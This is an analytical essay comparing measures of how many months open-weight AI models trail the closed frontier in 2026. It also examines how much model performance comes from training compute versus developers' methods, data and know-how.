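If the new limits on distillation and foreign computing power slow Chinese developers, open-weight models should fall further behind the closed frontier in 2027. Detecting this will require a reliable measure of the lag, but current measures give different results. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's ECI. On the four benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, K3 was not behind. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, also found that the gap between American and Chinese models varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

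Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### Epoch AI's averages

The ECI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%. Epoch chooses the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the known scores together. scaling01 prefers this to the Artificial Analysis index because nobody has to decide how much each test should count and models don't have to take every test.

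Epoch has used the ECI for several comparisons and has also measured the lag on narrower tests:

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | Jan to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to about Dec 2025 | 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | Oct 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
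| Open-weight and closed models, spatial reasoning | Sept 2026 | about 7 months |

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models had not yet been tested enough to get a score.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months, and because Epoch changed its method. In October it averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each score level. In May it averaged over days, measuring for each day how long ago the closed frontier was at the open-weight leader's level. An average over days can give more weight to a long period in which followers make no progress.

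The rule for deciding when one model has matched another matters more. In May, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times, each time drawing a random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 had therefore not caught up under the strict rule, but it could well have under the lenient one.

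For Chinese models, Epoch AI counted scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The average gap is also calculated over days, which may help explain why it is twice the first figure in the table, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The narrower tests give longer lags than the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026 and performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The spatial test uses 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Models' scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

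Government testers found a similar lag in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, and the lag was longer on the longer tasks. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

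### Counting when models cross a threshold

A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong measured the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using combined scores. It set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, the researchers counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so, which produced about 110 measurements.

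Each measurement was dated by the release of the open-weight model. Dating it by the closed model's release would have made recent lags look too short. If a closed model is six months old, only lags of six months or less can have been measured for it, and the thresholds that nobody else has reached yet would be missing.

Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. No benchmark was in both groups, so the growth in both is some evidence that the trend was real.

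Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves, which probably adds noise without favouring either side much. SPAR compared 194 such scores with independent results and found that the developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or 16 months behind

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's method and 16 months behind by the method used above for GPT-4's rivals. Both figures are correct, because the methods measure different things.

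Raschka measures the backward-looking gap, which is the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. He uses scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For Llama, the gap is 71 days, which goes back to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The longer replication lag is 497 days, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 until Llama matched it.

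The two figures are so far apart because the best closed models had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-4 scored about 126, Llama 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4. Llama scored about two points higher than GPT-4, and OpenAI had taken 14 months to make a similar gain. At the 25 points a year that scaling01 estimates for Anthropic in 2026, a two-point gain would take about one month.

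The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in July 2024, so by its October method there was briefly no gap. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, two months before Llama, although it scored one point lower.

The backward-looking gap also depends on the day of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka put it 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. If every new open-weight leader arrived 64 days behind and held its place for 100 days, the average over all days would be

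64 + 100 ÷ 2 = 114 days.

A lag averaged over days, like Epoch's in May, will be longer than the lags on release days, even if both are calculated from the same scores.

### What secret tests changed

All developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. If so, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is.

Artificial Analysis responded in September 2026 by giving more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 27 October, it released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, 60% of which comes from tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed model on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

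Even this comparison was generous, because Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. The best downloadable models scored 32 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), so the gap was 26 points on 27 October. It shrank to 12 about a week later.

Some people took the change as proof that open-weight models had been overrated. VnExpress's *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) quotes Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, who asked whether open models had been catching up or whether the tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, who usually defends open models, also thought the old ranking had overrated them.

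But Artificial Analysis changed the subjects of the tests as well as their secrecy. It dropped three tests, including one of scientific programming, and added two, one of which, Terminal-Bench Science, has 70 scientific research tasks. That test makes up 15% of the index. In Amazon's results, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 on a version of it and K3.1 Pro scored 35.7. If the scores in the index are similar, this test alone contributes

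0.15 × (61.2 − 35.7) ≈ 3.8 points

of the 12-point gap. Amazon could run the test itself, so secrecy does not explain this part. K3.1 Pro is simply weaker at scientific work.

The other new test, FrontierCode 2.0, is private, and open-weight models did fairly well on it. It has 132 programming tasks and grades each answer by whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. 杨 gives scores of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for K3.1 Pro. This is only one test, and Google's models are not the strongest at programming, but it shows that open-weight models do not always fall further behind on private tests.

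The gap in points had also varied widely before this change. In late April it was 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and the best open-weight models at 44, a gap of 16. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 within 3 points of Fable 5. A post reproduced by The Code shows a gap of 9 points by September, and K3.1 Pro then brought it back to 3. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times in these months, but new releases caused much of the variation.

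The LessWrong study is better evidence about secrecy because it covers many benchmarks and several years. It does not perfectly isolate the effect of secrecy, since its private and public benchmarks also differ in subject. For example, all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private.

### Other errors and their direction

Poor hosting makes the lag look longer than it is. Testers usually run open-weight models on rented computers. Those with secret questions often choose an outside host that promises to store nothing, because the developer's own service might keep the questions. If the host's software has a bug, the model's score falls. This affects private tests most, so it may explain some of the difference between public and private results. Testing a model on several hosts can often reveal the problem, but small losses of quality are hard to detect.

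Private tests may also favor closed models. OpenAI had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and companies could have seen questions from the ARC reasoning tests when testers sent them to closed models. Any benefit from this would have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the measured lag.

Luck also tends to lengthen the measured lag. Scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a good run, and testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones. If ten closed models and two open-weight models were equally capable, and random variation had a standard deviation of two points, the highest scorer of the ten would on average land about 3.1 points above its true level, and the highest of the two only about 1.1. The closed models would then appear two points ahead when there is no real difference.

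Missing results can make the lag look too long, if testers skipped the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, or too short, if they skipped the first such closed model. The LessWrong researchers discarded thresholds where either error seemed likely. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make the initial judgements, and overruled it in some cases where they thought it had discarded too much.

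The time between training and release usually makes the lag look too short as a measure of research progress. The relation is

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Counting from the end of training would lengthen Llama's 497-day lag to 715 days, minus however long Meta held Llama back. They estimate a 114-day delay for Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. They conclude that release delays are not new and so cannot explain why open-weight models now catch up faster.

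That is true if the delays are counted in days, but lags have also become shorter. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score at most 148 days after Fable 5 came out. A 114-day delay adds 77% to that lag, while GPT-4's longer delay adds only 44% to Llama's lag. Measuring from release dates therefore misses a larger share of the leader's advantage than it did in 2024, unless followers have also started holding their models back for longer.

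Measurements of the lag exclude models that a company never releases. Epoch and Raschka note that closed developers may have reached a given level earlier with private models. When K3 came out in July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back. Fable 5.1 came out about six weeks later.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose four benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the model that opened the era. The table shows the model pairs. The first interval starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023.

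| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6.0 |

They ran most of the tests themselves, with the software and settings people would have used when each model came out, which should reduce the hosting problem. They also tried to choose newer benchmarks for the agentic era, so developers would have had less time to train on them.

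But three eras are very few points for a trend, and other reasonable choices would weaken it. If GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests, replaces Opus 4.5, the lag falls by less than a third in the last era instead of by half. The first lag may be overstated, because DeepSeek-V2 had an ECI score of about 125 in May 2024, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 120. If it would also have beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo on their benchmarks, the first catch-up took 14 months at most. DeepSeek V3 also matched GPT-4o in seven months during the first era, faster than anyone matched o1-preview in the second.

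A measurement that doesn't divide history into eras also shows the lag shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the Artificial Analysis index to models from every year and kept only the 23 open-weight models that set a new record. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, while the leading open-weight models in the first half of 2026 were roughly 2 to 3.5 months behind. The index uses today's difficult tests, and the oldest models score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable.

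This result seems to contradict the LessWrong study, which found the shortest lag in January 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek V3's release. This is probably because R1, released that month, was a reasoning model, unlike V3. Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind, less than half of yaroslavvb's figure for V3. A trend line starting in December 2024 will therefore slope down much more steeply than one starting a month later.

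Raschka's own figures for the lag of leading open-weight models show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch later estimated a lag of six to seven months, which does not continue that narrowing, though the two groups used different tests.

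In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends and predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. A separate trend for Moonshot gave 8.6 months. Mythos Preview has no score on the Progress Index, but scaling01 put it within about a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. If Fable 5 is a fair substitute, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in just under seven months. This suggests that open-weight models improved faster in late 2026 than their earlier trend implied, though K3 also looked closer to the frontier on the Progress Index than on the ECI.

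The lag is shorter than it was in 2023 and early 2024, when open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Since January 2025, whether it has appeared to grow or shrink has depended on which tests are used. Indexes based largely on public tests mostly show the lag steady or shrinking, while the best collection of private tests showed it growing until the first half of 2026. That collection does not include Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, the two models most likely to have reversed the trend. Most of the evidence for late 2026 fits a lag of two to six months on widely used benchmarks and six to ten months on private or specialised ones.

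## How much performance comes from compute and how much from developers' know-how

Researchers can't tell from a follower's lag alone whether the follower has fewer chips than the leader or knows less about how to use them. To separate the two causes, they need compute figures that most closed developers don't disclose.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to separate the effects of compute and know-how using public data and outside estimates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that know-how matters much more for small, efficient models.

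### Four influences on a model's score

The study uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and rescales the results so that random guessing earns zero. Since no score can pass 100%, points near the top are harder to gain than points in the middle. The researchers therefore convert each score y into log-odds,

Y = ln(y ÷ (1 − y)),

which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. They then fit the equation

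Yᵢ = β₀ + β log₁₀(Cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ.

Here β₀ is a constant, Cᵢ is the training compute of model i, calculated as 6ND, and β is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The estimated β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% should score about 69% with ten times the compute.

The term δₜ depends only on when the model came out. The researchers divide the data into three periods of 9 to 12 months and count any improvement in scores for the same compute from one period to the next as progress that the whole field shared. νⱼ depends only on who built the model, and is the study's measure of secret sauce. Ten major developers each have their own value, and the rest fall into three groups by size. The last term, εᵢ, covers anything about a particular model that the other terms don't explain, such as an unusually good round of fine-tuning.

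A developer's effect is easier to grasp as a compute multiplier. Multiplying a model's compute by M adds β log₁₀(M) to its log-odds, so an effect of size ν is worth

M = 10^(ν ÷ β).

The study measures developer effects against a baseline of small developers. Microsoft's effect was 1.407, which means small developers would have needed about 61 times Microsoft's compute to get the same scores (10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789) = 10^1.78 ≈ 61). The multiplier for DeepSeek was 2.3.

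### What the MIT researchers found

The four influences overlap. Later models tend to be larger, for example, so the share of the variation in scores credited to compute depends on whether the researchers add it to the equation before or after the release date. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. If there were only two factors, and compute explained 40% of the variation when added first but only an additional 20% when added second, its share would be 30%.

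| Source of differences in score | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress | 3% | 5% |
| Developer | 18% | 14% |
| Individual model | 47% | 36% |

Progress shared across developers explains little of the difference in performance between these models because they were released within two and a half years of each other. Between the first and last periods, it still improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's threefold estimate. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

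To study the frontier, the researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. They also compared Google's Flan-UL2, the first model in their data to score 15%, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest later model to do so. The table shows the change in log-odds from each source.

| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
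|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 scored 30.2%, but by the study's figures GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. That extra compute alone should have produced a larger gap. The study's model-specific estimate for GPT-4.5 is negative, which means the model was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the basis for the headline figure of 80 to 90%. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to this gain in efficiency.

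Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute. But the 80 to 90% figure describes how the best models reached their scores, and does not measure how much of the gap between a leader and a follower at a given time comes from compute.

### Problems with the compute figures

The study's compute data are weakest for the most important models, because the sizes of 16 closed models, including GPT-4.5, are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When the analysis is repeated without those models, DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and frontier compute grows about 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold. The study reports that compute is still the largest source of improvement.

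Even 80-fold is probably much too high. The study puts DeepSeek V3's training compute at 10^25.8, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly what the formula 6ND gives with all of the model's parameters. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times Llama 2's compute. The gain from a fourfold increase is

0.789 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 0.48,

while the two scores are 1.84 apart in log-odds. (The study's table gives a total of 2.5 for this comparison, but that does not match the scores.) On these numbers, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement. The correction is rough, because fixing the figures for every mixture-of-experts model would change β as well. It does suggest that the study's main conclusion depends heavily on guesses about closed models. The same error may be why DeepSeek, a company famous for efficiency, has the lowest multiplier of the ten.

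The results also change if the analysis includes only the 61 larger models from major developers. A tenfold increase in compute then adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and shared progress is worth about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. The sample is small and many of its values are estimates, so neither set of figures deserves much confidence.

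The study's estimates for the closed frontier developers are too imprecise to show how much their proprietary know-how contributed. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but the 95% interval runs from roughly a fifth to more than 500, so OpenAI could have had an enormous hidden advantage over small developers or none at all.

The precisely estimated developer effects may not measure skill in the usual sense. The study's definition of a company's "secret sauce" includes good data and "teacher" models, so a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers looks more efficient, even if someone else trained that model. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters, then training the smaller version on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron,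 10^21.4 FLOP, matches only the training of the smaller version. It leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so at least some of the fiftyfold saving is an accounting error.

The study can also miss secrets that spread quickly. Suppose one company finds a way to double its efficiency in January 2024 and its rivals work it out by May. Both dates fall within a single period of the study, so most of the gain appears as shared progress. The discoverer's short lead goes into the unexplained remainder, because each developer's effect is a single average for the whole two and a half years. The study's "secret sauce" therefore includes only lasting advantages, and an industry full of secrets that each last a few months could produce the same results as one with hardly any.

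The data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because the researchers could not measure how much compute those models use when answering. When the researchers included these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. Several changes came within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the timing is not enough to identify which of them was responsible.

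### Where gains in efficiency come from

Estimates of how fast developers become more efficient vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading, because better data contributes too. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that efficiency improved about 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks such as software engineering, but somewhat less than threefold a year in predicting text, because developers had shifted their attention to later stages of training.

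The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. This measures how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, so it includes the benefits of distillation and of training for particular tests. It is weak evidence of how fast the leader's own methods improve.

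A 2024 study by Epoch AI and MIT estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind that gain. They removed the main innovations of those years from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

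Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending that trend to the largest models of 2023 let them explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Google had published the transformer design in 2017, so the largest single improvement of the period was available to everyone.

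Methods of this kind help rich developers most. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts saves only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that can run only small experiments might conclude that the method is hardly worth using.

Compute figures also reflect some know-how. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and the clusters get larger. If they succeed, the chips run at the same percentage of peak speed as the year before, while the models get bigger. An outsider then records rapid growth in compute and no progress in methods, although a less skilled team would have got less useful computation from the same chips.

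The 2024 study found that compute had contributed more to performance than algorithms had, and that compute's share was rising. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, told MIT's computer science laboratory that algorithms had probably improved at a steady rate while compute grew faster. The smaller share for algorithms therefore doesn't mean that algorithmic progress slowed.

### Whether know-how can make up for a tenth of the compute

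In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether followers could use cleverness to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho argued that a method can make up for the shortage only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because the gap is still tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

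A follower could try to invent better methods than the leader. Ho grants that scarce compute encourages this, since a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. They can also pay for the most sought-after researchers. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

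Copying is more promising, and Ho gives an example from biology. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without publishing its full design. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a rival using roughly half the training compute. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1's announcement.

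Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Leaders can also copy, especially from followers that publish their work. MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get everything they needed from others.

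Distillation narrows the gap further, and Ho guesses that it does so several-fold but less than tenfold. He concludes that the three approaches together probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might.

The argument's logic is sound, but it assumes a gap that outsiders can measure only roughly. In the six months after Ho wrote, Moonshot got closer to the frontier, which he had thought unlikely to happen soon. He may have underestimated the company's efficiency, or it may have had more chips than outsiders knew. There is stronger evidence that compute alone is not enough. Ho suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and Meta's huge training run for Behemoth never produced a model worth releasing.

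### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Newer evidence comes from inside OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that developers urgently needed shared safety measures. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

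L = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the base model gives to each correct next token. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

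Most of the improvement was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In a scaling law like DeepMind's, loss falls ever more slowly even if compute keeps growing by the same percentage. A sudden acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI greatly increased its compute, found much better methods or data, or both.

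OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so the record cannot show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from know-how. The size of the combined gain is also hard to estimate. With the exponents from DeepMind's formula, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times as much compute if perfect prediction were possible, but about 19 times as much if 0.5 of the loss were unavoidable because code is partly unpredictable. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the loss is unavoidable for its code, and DeepMind fitted its exponents to other data.

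In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. gw writes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its new methods to chips it had not previously been able to use well. On this account, know-how started the acceleration and compute sustained it. The explanation fits the timing, though gw presents it as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat, not as established fact.

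Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI used a small code sample and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how it splits text into tokens, which may affect comparisons across that change. But the recent fall came well after GPT-4o, so the tokenization change is unlikely to explain it.

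Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stressed that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can have a large effect. The table gives figures that Anthropic used, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and its last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

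| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though the company's products improved greatly.

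Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). Roughly half of recent progress in open-weight models therefore came from outside pretraining and isn't captured by loss, although Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models. Reinforcement learning needs plenty of both compute and know-how, so this estimate doesn't separate the two.

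It is also unclear why the ECI shows no acceleration to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's ECI capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late in applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, a company can reproduce a method within weeks, as Ho's rumour has it, and still take a year to get the full benefit. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

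Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in the same week that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so these Claude models used at most about 2.6 times as much compute and were far more capable. McCandlish's statement also makes the MIT study's figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, look doubtful.

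Anthropic's advantage over Meta in 2024 therefore came mostly from its methods and data, though compute probably helped it find them. A developer with ten times as many chips can test many more ideas, and may develop better methods even if its final training runs are no larger than its rivals'.

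## What short lags do and do not show about hidden insights

Better methods and data can clearly give a developer a large advantage, but a common argument from short lags concludes that hidden insights matter little:

1. If undisclosed insights drove progress, the company that had them would stay ahead for a long time.
2. Rivals match the leader within months.
3. So shared methods and compute drive progress.

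The second step is roughly right, since open-weight developers were two to ten months behind in late 2026, depending on the test. The first step is weak because an insight's importance is separate from how long it stays exclusive. An insight is important if developers who lack it need far more compute to do as well, and it is exclusive for as long as only one developer can use it. The transformer was very important but was exclusive for almost no time, because Google published it.

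A follower that lacks an insight can catch up in two ways. It can improve by other means until it no longer needs the insight, or it can learn the insight and train a new model. If both companies have the same compute, the lag is the shorter of

12 × ln M ÷ ln 3 months and L + T months.

M is how many times more compute the follower needs without the insight, L is the time until it learns the insight, and T is the time it needs to train a model. The first expression assumes that the follower's other methods become three times as efficient each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the field. Suppose that the follower learns the insight after four months and trains for three:

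| Compute the insight saves (M) | Catching up without it | Learning it and training | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 months | 7 months | 4.4 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 7 months | 7 months |

A seven-month lag would show that no important insight had stayed exclusive for much longer than that. It would be almost no guide to how much an insight was worth, because the tenfold and hundredfold insights produce the same lag.

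The third step has a related problem, because some of the methods that labs now share were secret last year, such as how to train a reasoning model. For the same reason, the MIT study could not rule out that labs have many short-lived secrets.

### Five other explanations for a short lag

The evidence that publication explains short lags is mixed. If it does, rivals should catch up fastest with the models whose developers disclose the most. LLaMA fits this prediction, since Meta had documented it closely and two researchers rebuilt it in about four months. But rivals took 12 to 15 months to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper, and about 12 months to match GPT-4, whose methods OpenAI withheld.

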